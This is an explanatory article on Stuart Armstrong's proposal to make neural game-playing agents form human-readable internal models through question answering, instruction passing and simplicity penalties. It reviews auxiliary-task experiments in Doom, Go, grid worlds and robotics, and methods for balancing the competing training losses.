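# Training neural networks to form human-readable internal models with question answering, instruction passing and simplicity penalties

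## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network that plays a game well may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a description of the game. Several lines of research try to change this by training the network to form an internal model whose parts match things people can name, such as an enemy, a wall or the number of lives left. In October 2021 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a small project of this kind. In one version, the network would answer questions about the game while learning to play it, under strong pressure towards simplicity. In the other, it would pass instructions to a second player that could react only to features people had named. Armstrong thinks human values reside partly in people's mental models, and he wanted to practise finding such models in machines before anyone tried to find them in humans.

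### Networks, policies and heads

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a fixed rule to the total (for instance, replacing negative totals with zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. During training, an optimisation procedure measures the network's error as a single number, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

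In a video game, the input may be the pixels of the screen and the output a choice of move. The agent's policy is the rule that maps a situation to a move, or to a probability for each move. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays without being given the correct move for each screen and collects a score, called the reward. The training procedure then makes the moves that tended to precede high rewards more likely. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives a simple scoring rule for games like chess or StarCraft: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This score carries no information about what a bishop is, so if the network forms a category for bishops, it does so because the category helped it win.

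One network can have several outputs. Its shared layers, the trunk, turn the pixels into intermediate activations, and separate output layers, the heads, take these as input. The policy head chooses the moves. A question head reports the value of a named feature, a property of the game that people chose and labelled in advance. Training the question head is an auxiliary task, an extra objective alongside the main one of playing well, and its errors alter the weights of both the trunk and the head. The policy head can therefore use whatever the trunk learns for answering questions, but there is no guarantee that it will, because it can give those activations a weight of zero.

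The remaining ingredient is a simplicity penalty, a term in the loss that charges the network for complexity. A common version adds up the squares of all the weights, so that a large weight survives training only if it improves performance by more than it costs. Other versions charge for active units or for connections. With all the pieces in place, training lowers a sum of this form:

total loss = playing loss + a × answering loss + b × complexity

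People choose the numbers a and b. Armstrong writes no formula, but his "strong simplicity prior/regulariser" corresponds to a large b. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Daniel Filan hoped, more ambitiously, for training that regularises a model for transparency directly. Simplicity is much easier to put into a loss, because a program can add up squared weights but has no comparable way to measure whether a person would understand them. However, simplicity is only a stand-in for transparency, since even a very small network can be unreadable.

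### Agents with and without a model

A model-based agent has a component that takes the current situation in a game and a candidate move, and predicts a likely next situation. The agent plans by comparing these predictions. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, works this way and learns its predictor from experience. A model-free agent has no such predictor. Q-learning, the textbook example, learns the total reward to expect after making each move in each situation, and the agent picks the move with the highest expected total. Policy-gradient methods, which are also model-free in their basic form, adjust the policy directly.

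Neither of these model-free methods requires a description of the game. Sergei Volodin, whose thesis work used a simplicity prior to find readable causal models, illustrated this in a comment on Armstrong's post. His example was Cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A crude policy of moving the cart in whichever direction the pole leans is enough. The same policy works for a range of pole and cart masses, so nobody could recover the masses by studying it. Volodin offered this as a prediction about agents that learn only a policy, and he had not tested it on harder games. It is a convincing explanation of why a model can be absent, because an agent can often play well without fully understanding the game.

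In a model-based agent, the model is easy to locate because the designers built a sub-module and labelled it "model". A model-free agent has no such sub-module, so if training has produced something that functions as a model, it is somewhere in the activations, in a form that nobody designed.

Armstrong uses the word "model" more narrowly than some of his readers do. When one reader asked which kinds of human learning he would leave out, he replied that vertigo, lust, pain reactions and some fear responses involve no model. He said that looking outside and shivering doesn't involve one either, but reasoning about what to do about the cold does. He added that people often drive to work without consciously modelling anything. His rule of thumb was that the more a process resembles Q-learning, the less it is model-based.

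### Armstrong's post

Armstrong (2021) set out the proposal in *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*, a forum post that takes about two minutes to read and is dated 5 October 2021 in the forum's archive. It belongs to *AI Safety Subprojects*, a six-part series that Armstrong began on 20 September to support two larger projects. One was about what happens to an agent's goals when the concepts that define them stop fitting new circumstances, which he calls model splintering. The other, the parent of this subproject, was about learning the preferences of irrational agents. He wanted each subproject to use terms familiar in ordinary machine learning, interest people in that field for its own sake, and have a solution that would extend to the big problems of AI safety. He warned that he might re-edit the posts often. The text is a sketch for discussion, and it is fair to judge it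 as one.

The proposal's motive comes from Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019, which aimed to combine a person's preferences into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the agenda's building blocks as simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using when they showed or stated it. The model matters because the same choice can come from different models. Suppose two people both take the stairs, one for the exercise and the other because the lift sometimes sticks. Repairing the lift would change only the second person's choice. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong makes a related distinction between black-box knowledge of an agent, a full map from its inputs to its outputs, and white-box knowledge, which covers its internals. A finite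 record of past behaviour does not give even the full black-box map, and it would not distinguish the two people until the lift was repaired.

In Armstrong's view, an AI needs access to the mental models behind people's thinking to learn what they value. Human brains are a messy place to start, but artificial neural networks resemble them at least superficially and can be inspected. The available agents were not good to practise on, however, because they were either model-free or had a model that their designers had put in by hand, so finding it took no skill. Armstrong needed an agent with a model that nobody had put there, so he proposed forcing a network to build one "that we can somewhat understand".

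One reader doubted the analogy. He thought the human brain is also built with an explicit model, whose contents are learned, and that whether a given synapse belongs to it should have a straightforward answer. If so, a copy of MuZero would be a better stand-in for a person than a model-free agent. He added that reading weights and activations has no counterpart in learning human values, because real-time brain scanning of that quality will probably not exist. Armstrong replied that the question about synapses has no easy answer, at least without more thought about what counts as a model in human reasoning, and that by the time such scanners exist, people might know what to look for. The objection weakens the case for this project as preparation for neuroscience. It doesn't affect the engineering question of whether training can put readable categories into a network and get the network to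 act on them, which is worth answering for artificial agents alone.

In Armstrong's question-answering route, an ordinary deep-learning agent learns a game and is also trained to answer questions about features specified in advance, such as the number of spaceships currently on the screen. Multi-objective optimisation, which trains one network on several losses at once with some rule for trading them off, combines the two tasks with the strong simplicity penalty. He claims only that this "may force" the agent to play using the categories it constructed for answering. Roughly, the idea is that one set of categories serving both purposes could incur a smaller penalty than two. He does not name a game, and when Volodin asked whether the answers would be in natural language or some symbolic form, the discussion did not settle the question. Another reader objected that a model has to predict the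 future, and that counting ships does not do this.

Armstrong calls the instruction route more direct. The network, or instructor, observes the game but does not play it. It sends instructions or advice to a second entity, the executor, which plays the game and can react only in terms of features that people have specified. The instructor must translate the state of the game into those features before the executor can do anything useful. Armstrong compares this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Both involve compression, but an ordinary autoencoder learns its own code, whereas here people fix the vocabulary beforehand and the output is a move in the game.

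Both routes require people to choose the features. Armstrong hoped to avoid this by finding ways to force an agent to use a model without anyone specifying it, but he gave no procedure for doing so. He mentioned transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is applied to another, and thought it possible that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and other transformer networks already generated something that could be called an internal model.

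Researchers would then search the agent for the model, in a process Armstrong patterns on OpenAI Microscope, a tool for visualising what each neuron in an image classifier reacts to. They would try to find where the model is, how the network encodes it and how the rest of the network accesses it. Next, they would change the agent's architecture and repeat the search to learn whether the findings hold in general or only for one design.

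He lists three research aims. The first is to find out how feasible it is to force a reinforcement-learning agent to construct mental models at all. The second is to find out how easy such models are to identify, and whether they are spread out or tightly localised, stable, and reused for other purposes. The third is to see whether the results lead to further research or apply directly to dealings between AI and people. Volodin raised a drawback that the post does not discuss. A good model lets an agent plan and helps it generalise, so a method that succeeded would also make agents more capable and might bring powerful AI sooner.

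Searches for the post's title and through Armstrong's later papers found no published results from the project, though they could have missed an experiment by other people under another name. The closest related work is a paper on CoinRun, a simple platform game that also appears in the title of another subproject in the series. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report an agent that settles on the intended goal when the training data fit more than one. This result concerns goals and does not show whether answering questions gives a network a model that it then uses to play.

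### Dodging spaceships and counting them

Armstrong's question about spaceships would be convenient to test in a game where the player's ship moves left or right along the bottom of the screen while enemy spaceships come down from the top, between one and six at a time. The agent earns a point for every second it survives, and a collision ends the game. The policy head picks the direction. A question head outputs a count of the spaceships on the screen, and training penalises it for every wrong count.

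To play this game reasonably well, the agent may need only the direction of the nearest spaceship. If that ship is to the left, the agent moves right, however many ships there are. A trained network could therefore contain one small circuit that finds the direction and feeds the policy head, and another that counts ships and feeds the question head, with no information passing between them. It would dodge well and count perfectly, but three claims that are easy to confuse would not all be true of it.

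- **The network can report the feature.** On screens it has not met before, the question head returns the right number. This is simple to check, and the two-circuit network passes.
- **The network uses the feature to play.** If researchers reach into the trunk and change the internal count from two to five, leaving everything else alone, the moves change in the way that five ships would call for. The two-circuit network fails, since its policy head receives nothing from the count.
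- **The network uses the feature as people do.** The internal quantity that steers play is the number of spaceships in the ordinary sense, and it remains so in situations that training did not cover.

The failure on use isn't a defect in the agent, because a competent agent has no reason to respond to the number of ships in a game where that number makes no difference to good play. Asking it more questions doesn't give it a reason. The choice of features therefore matters as much as the method. If the player has a single bomb that clears the screen, and it is best saved until at least four ships are present, the number of ships affects when the agent should use it.

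Even then the network may rely on something other than a count. If all the ships in training are the same size, the total area of lit pixels is proportional to their number. A network that divides this area by the size of one ship will report the correct number, and it may also use that figure to decide whether to drop the bomb. The first time a single huge ship appears, the question head returns "four" and the network drops the bomb, though a person would have counted one ship. Armstrong's hedged sentence about forcing the agent to use its categories covers only whether the network uses the feature it reports. His aim requires more, because an AI that is to read human values out of human mental models has to find the categories people actually have.

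Agents that rely on a different cue from the intended one are a well-documented problem. In CoinRun, the player is supposed to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles, and by default the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues in which agents were trained on such levels and then tested on levels with the coin elsewhere. When the coin was in the middle, the agent ran to the end and typically ignored the coin. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward. The agent had no question head, so the experiment does not show what effect answering questions would have had. But changing the training levels can be enough to fix the problem, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.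 Any benefit claimed for question answering must be compared with this simpler remedy.

Someone who accepts Armstrong's aim can take one of three positions on how to get an agent to use readable categories. The first is that shared training is enough, because an agent that answers questions and plays from the same trunk, with a penalty on complexity, will come to use its categories for answering in its play as well. The second is that the named features must be the only route from what the network sees to what the agent does. The third is that people should train the network to predict what happens next, let it form whatever categories prediction requires, and look for the familiar ones afterwards, instead of imposing categories on it.

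## Teaching an agent to report named features while it learns to play

The argument that shared training is enough is that correcting wrong answers changes the trunk, and the policy head uses the trunk's output. Agents trained this way have learned faster, sometimes much faster, in Doom, Go and small puzzle worlds. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the named features themselves.

### How a wrong answer changes the policy head's input

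Suppose the question head in the spaceship game computes its count as a weighted sum of the trunk's final activations, and it reports three ships on a screen with five. If the answering loss is the squared error, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The training procedure then works backwards to compute the gradient for each activation, which is how fast the loss would change if that activation rose slightly. The gradient equals 2 × (3 − 5) × w, where w is the weight that the question head gives to the unit. For a unit with a weight of 0.5 the gradient is −2, so a slightly higher activation would have reduced the error. The gradient is zero for a unit with a weight of zero, so the wrong answer gives no signal to change that unit's activation.

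The procedure carries these gradients back through the layers that produced the activations and adjusts their weights, so that the first unit responds more strongly to crowded screens. The playing loss sends its own gradient into the same layers, and the two add up:

gradient on the trunk = gradient from playing + a × gradient from answering

The answering loss does not update the policy head's weights, because the answer does not depend on them. It changes only the head's input, so on the next crowded screen the head receives a higher activation from that unit, whether or not this helps it choose a move. The head's weight on the unit will grow only if that lowers the playing loss.

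The policy is likely to use the features learned for answering questions in many cases. An agent that crashes after 40 seconds may have made hundreds of moves, and its score doesn't show which one was the mistake. The label for the number of ships is exact and arrives with every frame. The answering loss can therefore build ship detectors in the trunk long before the reward would, and the policy head then only has to put weight on activations that already exist.

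Training an agent to report a named feature may also help it learn skills that don't use that feature. The agent's trunk has to find the ships whether the agent is counting them or steering away from the nearest one. The circuits for counting and dodging could therefore share their early layers and separate only near the end. If they do, the counting questions would help the agent learn to dodge sooner.

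The idea of training a network on auxiliary tasks is older than deep learning. *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to a 1990 paper by Suddarth and Kergosien, who presented such tasks as hints that made a network learn faster and perform better. In 2016 Jaderberg and colleagues gave reinforcement-learning agents auxiliary tasks based on changes in pixels and on rewards. These tasks need no human labels, and they don't correspond to anything a person would normally ask about a game. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the benefits researchers now claim for auxiliary tasks: a learning signal when rewards are rare, less overfitting and better exploration. The extra heads are usually used only for training. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James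 and colleagues, 2026) points out that these heads do not affect how the finished agent acts, so someone could delete the question head after training without changing the agent's moves.

### Finding enemies in Doom

Doom is a shooting game in which the player sees a three-dimensional world through the character's eyes. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) wanted an agent that could use only the pixels on the screen to win deathmatches, where the aim is to kill as many opponents as possible. Their first agent used a form of Q-learning with a memory for earlier frames, and it fired indiscriminately. A small penalty for using ammunition did not change this, and a large one stopped the agent from firing at all. They suspected that it could not detect enemies accurately.

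Lample and Chaplot therefore modified the game engine to label every frame with whether each kind of entity, such as an enemy, a weapon or a health pack, was visible. The agent's first layers were convolutional, meaning that they detect the same local patterns all over the image. Their output went to a new question head and to the memory module, which fed the choice of action. Training minimised the playing loss and the answering loss together. The labels were available only during training, and the memory module never received them. Although the engine could label many kinds of entity, Lample and Chaplot used only one feature, whether an enemy was visible.

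The question head reached 90% accuracy within a few hours, while training the whole agent took up to a week. After 65 hours on a known map, with a rocket launcher as the only weapon, the best ratio of kills to deaths was below 2.0 without the question head and above 4.0 with it. Lample and Chaplot found that detection accuracy correlated with how well the agent eventually played, and they used this accuracy as an early indicator when choosing their settings.

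As an alternative, Lample and Chaplot used a separate network to predict the game features and fed its predictions into the memory module as an extra input. This should have worked if the agent only needed to know whether an enemy was there, but the agent did no better than the original one without game features. They concluded that sharing the convolutional layers was decisive, though they gave no scores for the alternative.

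A likely explanation is that an agent can't aim if it knows only whether an enemy is present. Enemies in Doom appear at various distances and angles, so the shared layers had to learn to detect them in many parts of the image. According to Lample and Chaplot, the output of these layers often contains the enemies' positions as well as their presence. The agent needs those positions to shoot, and it learned them without position labels. The experiment is strong evidence that adding a question head can change the shared layers in ways that improve play, but it also suggests that the agent benefited more from the features learned for answering the question than from the answer.

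In the finished agent, the answer does affect play, through a hand-written rule. A second network, trained to explore the map and collect items, takes over whenever the question head reports no enemy or the ammunition runs out. On maps that the agent had not seen in training, this raised the kill-to-death ratio from 3.12 to 6.94. Armstrong's proposal depends on training to connect a reported value to an agent's behavior without such a rule.

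### Predicting who owns the board in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a board, and whoever has occupied or surrounded more points at the end wins, after a correction for the advantage of moving first. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Its network suggested moves and predicted the winner, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The network got little feedback for learning to predict the winner, because each game gives only one win or loss, and a single blunder can decide it.

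KataGo, an open-source program, follows the same design with several additions. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observed that the result of a game follows directly from finer facts that the finished board supplies for free, namely who owns each point and by how much the winner is ahead. He trained the network to predict both. The ownership loss is

ownership loss = −(1.5 / b²) × Σ o(l, p) × log ô(l, p)

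where the sum runs over every point l on the board and both players p. The target o(l, p) is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it. The prediction is ô(l, p), and b is the width of the board, which varied between 9 and 19 in training. Dividing by b² keeps large boards from dominating the loss.

Two further losses concern the final score difference x. The network outputs a probability q(x) for every possible difference, and the target p(x) is 1 for the actual one and 0 for all others:

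exact-score loss = −0.02 × Σ p(x) × log q(x)

near-score loss = 0.02 × Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the total target and predicted probabilities of all differences smaller than x. The exact-score loss depends only on the probability given to the right answer, so it treats an error of one point the same as an error of fifty. The near-score loss increases with the distance from the right answer. If the network puts all its probability on a score one point away from the truth, P and Q differ at one value of x and the loss is 0.02. If that score is fifty points away, they differ at fifty values and the loss is 1.

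KataGo's full loss also contains a simplicity penalty, 0.00003 times the sum of the squares of all the weights, so it has every component of Armstrong's proposal. But Wu included the penalty to keep the weights from growing, which would have slowed learning in a network of this design. Nothing in the paper suggests that he expected it to make the network use the categories it reports when choosing moves, and he did not test whether it did.

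Wu attributes the benefit of these targets to better credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a judgement was wrong. Suppose the program loses because it misjudged one corner of the board. The result alone doesn't identify that corner as the cause. The ownership loss produces large errors at the points in that corner, and the corrections to the trunk concentrate there. Wu proposed that, in general, when a result is made up of separate events or correlates strongly with them, predicting those events is likely to help.

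To measure how much each addition contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days and rated the resulting programs on the Elo scale. The complete system reached 1329. Without the ownership and score targets it reached only 1139, a gap at which the complete system would win about three games in four. It also took about 1.65 times as long as the complete system to reach that lower rating. This was the largest loss among the six components he removed. Removing a different auxiliary task, predicting the opponent's next move, lowered the rating to 1255, which took about 1.30 times as long to reach as with the complete system. Wu calls these time ratios approximate. The ownership and score targets still gave an advantage at the end of the runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals.

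The 1.65 may not measure only what the trunk gained. KataGo's search prefers moves that lead to a higher predicted score, as well as moves that make a win more likely, so the designer built one of the network's predictions directly into play, as with the enemy detector in Doom. Removing the score targets may therefore have impaired the search as well as the training signal. The ownership prediction has no such role in the search Wu describes, but he removed the two together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

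People can also read the ownership head's output. It is a map of the board showing which areas the network predicts each player will hold, and a Go player can compare it with their own judgement point by point.

### Choosing between features that earn the same reward

Armstrong wants the questions to help the agent learn the same skill faster, but he also needs them to influence which categories it uses to play. The most relevant experiment is in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Agents entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. In the basic version, one object was unique in a single respect, such as its colour or texture, and the objects came in matching pairs in every other respect.

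During training, an extra head had to produce two kinds of short sentences. When the agent was next to an object, the head had to describe the object, for instance as a red striped triangle in a corner. After the agent made a choice, the head had to state why the choice was right or wrong, for instance that the object was the only striped one. The agent never received these sentences as input and did not need them in the test. In a two-dimensional world, agents trained on the sentences chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In a three-dimensional world, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, where random choice among four objects would give 25%.

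For the ambiguous-feature experiment, Lampinen and colleagues changed the training rooms so that one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and an agent could earn full reward by following any of the three. They trained some agents without sentences and others with sentences that mentioned only one of these features. They then tested every agent in rooms where one object had the unique colour, another the unique shape and a third the unique texture. Agents trained without sentences chose the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents trained to explain colour chose by colour in 95.5% of tests, those trained to explain shape chose by shape in 87.5%, and those trained to explain texture chose by texture in 86.2%.

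The reward was identical in all these conditions, so the sentences must have made the difference. The result shows more than faster learning, because the agents were in a kind of room that training had not included. This experiment supports the first position better than any other in this area.

However, the sentences contained more information about the task than answers to Armstrong's questions would. Some explained that an object was correct because of its texture, while a count of spaceships gives no hint about why a move was good. The ambiguous-feature experiment combined these explanations with descriptions of objects' properties, with three training runs per condition. Lampinen and colleagues tested the two kinds of sentence separately in the basic tasks. Agents given only property descriptions still learned the two-dimensional tasks, though more slowly than with both kinds, and did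 about as well as with both in the three-dimensional tasks.

The results differed on a harder task, in which the agent had a magic wand that could change one property of an object. It had to experiment over three trials to discover which property mattered, then make a final choice. Agents given both kinds of sentence succeeded in 90.5% of the difficult episodes, compared with 24.6% for agents given neither. Agents given only descriptions learned nothing on these levels, so naming features was evidently not enough when the agent also had to work out which one the reward depended on.

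Several control experiments narrow down why the sentences helped. Agents that had to reconstruct the whole image, a far richer target, did not master the two-dimensional task without sentences, so the benefit did not come from the amount of extra training signal. Random sentences unrelated to the room did not help either, so producing structured text was not enough. The head learned its sentences well before the agent mastered the game, which fits the idea that the trunk learns the categories first and the policy learns to use them afterwards.

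One control casts doubt on the first position. In half of their episodes, some agents played a simpler game in which they received a word such as "red" and had to choose the matching object. This also forced them to learn the properties, yet they did no better at finding the odd one out than agents without such practice. Lampinen and colleagues first suspected that the two games interfered with each other, but giving each game its own policy head made no real difference. There were only two runs per condition, but it seems that an agent can need a category for one task and fail to benefit from it in another, even though both tasks share a trunk.

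### Telling the agent instead of asking it

Supplying a useful feature's value as an input, which would be the simplest approach, failed in Doom. Lampinen and colleagues' agents also gained nothing from receiving the sentences as input. When the agents also had to predict the sentences, receiving them was harmful, presumably because an agent can copy a sentence from input to output without learning anything about the objects.

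Go is an exception. KataGo's inputs include facts that a program computes from the board, such as whether a group of stones is about to be captured in a particular forced sequence. Removing these inputs, along with two minor rules about passing, reduced the rating from 1329 to 1168. Go may differ from Doom because working out a forced sequence takes many steps of reading ahead, which the inputs spare the network at every move. In Doom, a network with good detectors can easily compute whether an enemy is visible, and the agent needed those detectors anyway.

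Having the agent predict the number of ships also suits Armstrong's purpose better than telling it the number. An agent that is told the number doesn't need to form the category itself, so there would be no such category to find inside it.

### When the questions do not help, or do harm

Nasir and colleagues give the most systematic recent account of when a question head is worth having. Their agents explored 60 small grid worlds, seeing only the area just in front of them, and received a single reward at the end if they had achieved a goal they had not been told. The question head filled in a fixed template with the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, whether the last move had brought progress, and what the agent was carrying. The simulator supplied almost all the labels, but the label for progress came from the agent's own estimate of its prospects, so that answer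 describes the agent as much as the game.

On the easiest 15 tasks, where the goal object was already on the grid, the question head made no difference to the final result. On the next 15, where the agent first had to create the object by bringing other objects together, agents with the head did better on every task. They also did better on 40% of the harder tasks that required placing two objects side by side. Neither kind of agent could solve the other 60% of those tasks, or any in the hardest group.

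The choice of questions affected how well the agents did. On one task from the second group, agents that reported only their position and progress did well, while those that reported only the goal and subgoal did badly, although these seem the most useful things to know. On another task from the same group, reporting everything was worse on average than leaving some items out. Nasir and colleagues explain this by comparing it to human navigation, where knowing a landmark is little help to people who don't know where they are. The explanation is plausible, but they studied the effect of question choice closely on only a few tasks.

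They also trained probes to read facts from the trunk. The probes could recover whether the target object was in view much more easily from agents trained with the full set of questions than from agents trained on reward alone, even though the template didn't include this fact. So, as in Doom, the questions affected what the trunk encoded beyond the features they named. Part of the difference may be due to some agents being better at the task, since an agent that solves its task probably relies more on tracking the target than one that wanders about.

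Auxiliary tasks without named features show a similar pattern. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes agents that had to predict their own next internal state, which was crucial for learning in some environments and detrimental in others. The paper conjectures that an extra task preserves information in the network when the reward is uninformative, but interferes when the reward already guides learning well. Consistent with the first part of this conjecture, Lampinen and colleagues found no benefit from sentences when the odd one out differed only in colour or position, the features their agents learned most readily without help.

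The clearest harm comes from robotics. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, started from a network that had already learned from a vast number of images and texts, and trained it to control a simulated robot arm from written instructions. The question head had to mark where the gripper would next touch something. They compared several ways of connecting it:

| Connection | Average success | Success on tasks that test understanding of the instruction |
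|---|---|---|
| No question head | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| Answer gradients reach the trunk | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Gradients blocked, head's features fed to the policy, connection starts at zero | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| Gradients blocked, head's features fed to the policy, connection starts at random values | 96.2% | 96.2% |

This looks like the reverse of the result in Doom, where sharing the trunk was decisive and feeding predictions back in did not help. Two differences probably explain most of it. First, the Doom agent's trunk started untrained, so the answer gradients had nothing to damage, whereas the robot's trunk had already learned to connect words with objects. Second, Lample and Chaplot fed back only the predicted features, while An and colleagues fed back a rich set of activations from the middle of the question head. They avoided the final map because it discards too much of what the head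 has computed.

The difference between the last two rows bears on the first position. When the connection from the question head to the policy started at zero, it stayed at a few percent of full strength. An and colleagues explain that the policy could already extract the same information from the trunk, though not as easily, so training put almost no pressure on the connection to strengthen. A policy may not use a category even when it is available right next to where the policy chooses its actions.

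These figures come from one benchmark, with one training run per row, and the run with harmful gradients used a preliminary version of the system. But a drop from 90.6% to 62.0% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and there is independent evidence of the cause. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) compared the gradients of the action loss and an auxiliary loss while training another robot policy. Early on, the gradients often pointed in opposing directions, so a step that improved one task made the other worse. A procedure that removes the conflicting part of the auxiliary gradient activated 11,152 times in 20,000 training steps. The conflict faded as training went on.

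### Better play without the reported category

A question head can make an agent learn faster, and it gives people a running report that they can check against the game. The studies in Doom, Go and the grid worlds compare agents trained with and without questions on how accurately they answer and how well they play. An improvement in both could mean that the agent uses the reported category to play, or only that the answering and playing heads share better detectors.

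The ambiguous-feature experiment comes closer to separating these explanations, because the agents' choices followed the feature they had learned to explain. But the evidence covers only choices between objects, and the agents could have based those choices on an internal quantity that only coincides with texture in those rooms. In one version of the robot study, better play clearly did not depend on consulting the question head. This version had a connection that started at zero, and its success on the instruction-following tasks was 4.2 points higher than without a head. Success remained at that level when An and colleagues switched off the connection during the test.

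## Balancing playing well against answering well

Anyone who trains an agent to play and answer questions at the same time has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with a lost game. The combined loss is playing loss + λ × answering loss + μ × complexity, where λ and μ replace the earlier weights a and b.

In *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*, Armstrong mentions multi-objective optimisation but does not choose a rule for the trade-off. Researchers have developed many such rules. The choice of rule affects how well the agent does at each task, but has much less effect on whether it uses the same categories for both.

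If λ is zero, wrong answers add nothing to the loss, and the agent is an ordinary game player with an untrained question head. If λ is very large, the answering loss controls every trunk weight that affects the answer, and the policy head has to use activations trained for counting. But the question head might not use some units in the trunk, and those still receive only the playing gradient. So even a very large λ doesn't make the policy depend on the count if the trunk has enough of these units.

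If μ is zero, the network can be as complicated as its size allows. If μ is very large, training shrinks the weights almost to zero and the output is the same for every screen. In the spaceship game, with one to six ships equally common, the best constant answer is 3.5, which has an average squared error of about 2.9. The useful values lie in between and are hard to guess because the three terms have different units. In KataGo, for instance, Wu's weights for the score losses and the simplicity penalty differed by a factor of more than 600.

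### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

One network dominates another if it is at least as good at both playing and answering, and better at one of them. A network is Pareto optimal if no other network dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that such networks achieve. Moving along the front makes the network better at one task and worse at the other. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that nobody can rank two networks on the front without deciding how much each task matters.

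A fixed λ looks like a way of making that decision, but it can rule out some points on the front altogether. Suppose that only three networks are possible and that complexity costs nothing:

| Network | Playing loss | Answering loss | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good player | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Good answerer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All-rounder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

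All three are Pareto optimal, but the all-rounder never has the lowest total, because it beats the good player only if λ is above 1.5 and the good answerer only if λ is below about 0.67. On a graph of the two losses, it lies above the straight line between the other two, so the front is non-convex there. If both its losses were 0.4, it would have the lowest total for any λ between about 0.67 and 1.5.

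*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the general rule that weighted sums find solutions only on the convex part of the front. One remedy is to minimise the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. With equal weights, this selects the all-rounder, because its largest loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others. *SIMS* (2026) describes a smoothed version of this remedy that works with ordinary gradient training.

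For networks with a shared trunk, how much this matters depends on the trunk's width. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analysed linear networks, which apply no non-linear function to their units' outputs. When the shared layer had fewer units than there were tasks, minimising weighted sums of the task losses could not in general reach the whole front, and tended to miss the balanced points. When the layer had at least as many units as tasks, every task could reach its own best loss at once, so the front shrank to a single point that any positive weights could find. Hu and colleagues note that the same holds for non-linear networks if they are wide enough.

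### Setting a required score and accuracy

People often know how well they need an agent to perform, even when they have no idea what λ should be. They can then state the problem as

minimise complexity, subject to score ≥ S and accuracy ≥ A

where S is the required average score and A the required share of correct answers. A standard way to solve such a problem is to give each requirement its own adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

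complexity + α × (S − score) + β × (A − accuracy)

Training changes the network to lower this expression and changes α and β, which can't go below zero, to raise it. After each step, β increases by η × (A − accuracy), where η is a small step size. If the required accuracy A is 0.95, the current accuracy is 0.75 and η is 0.1, β rises by 0.02. Once accuracy reaches 0.97, β falls by 0.002 a step, so the score and simplicity gradually count for more relative to accuracy.

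Score and accuracy don't have usable gradients, so the network itself trains on the playing and answering losses instead. Dividing every term by α gives the original formula, with λ = β/α and μ = 1/α. Adjusting the multipliers during training is therefore a way to find λ and μ.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for this approach whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one example, they wanted to train a classifier with half its connections removed. Getting within one percentage point of that target took seven complete training runs with different fixed penalties, whereas a constrained method can do it in one.

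Ramirez and colleagues also give a small problem that no fixed penalty solves. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.6, the solution has cos x = 0.8. If the loss is instead cos x + c × sin x, the minimum is at x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit. For every c above 1 it is at x = 0, where sin x is well under the limit but cos x is as large as possible. Lagrange multipliers found the right answer at every limit they tried, though this needed a more heavily damped update than the simple one above. They acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that an agent may meet a requirement in training but miss it on new data.

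The constrained form suits Armstrong's purpose, since he presumably wants the simplest agent that plays and answers well enough. Volodin had already used Lagrange multipliers in his thesis to find causal models with as few connections as possible, though the method worked only in small grid worlds and toy benchmarks.

### When a step that helps play harms the answers

All these rules define which network the training should aim for. Other work changes the individual training steps, because a step that improves play may make the answers worse.

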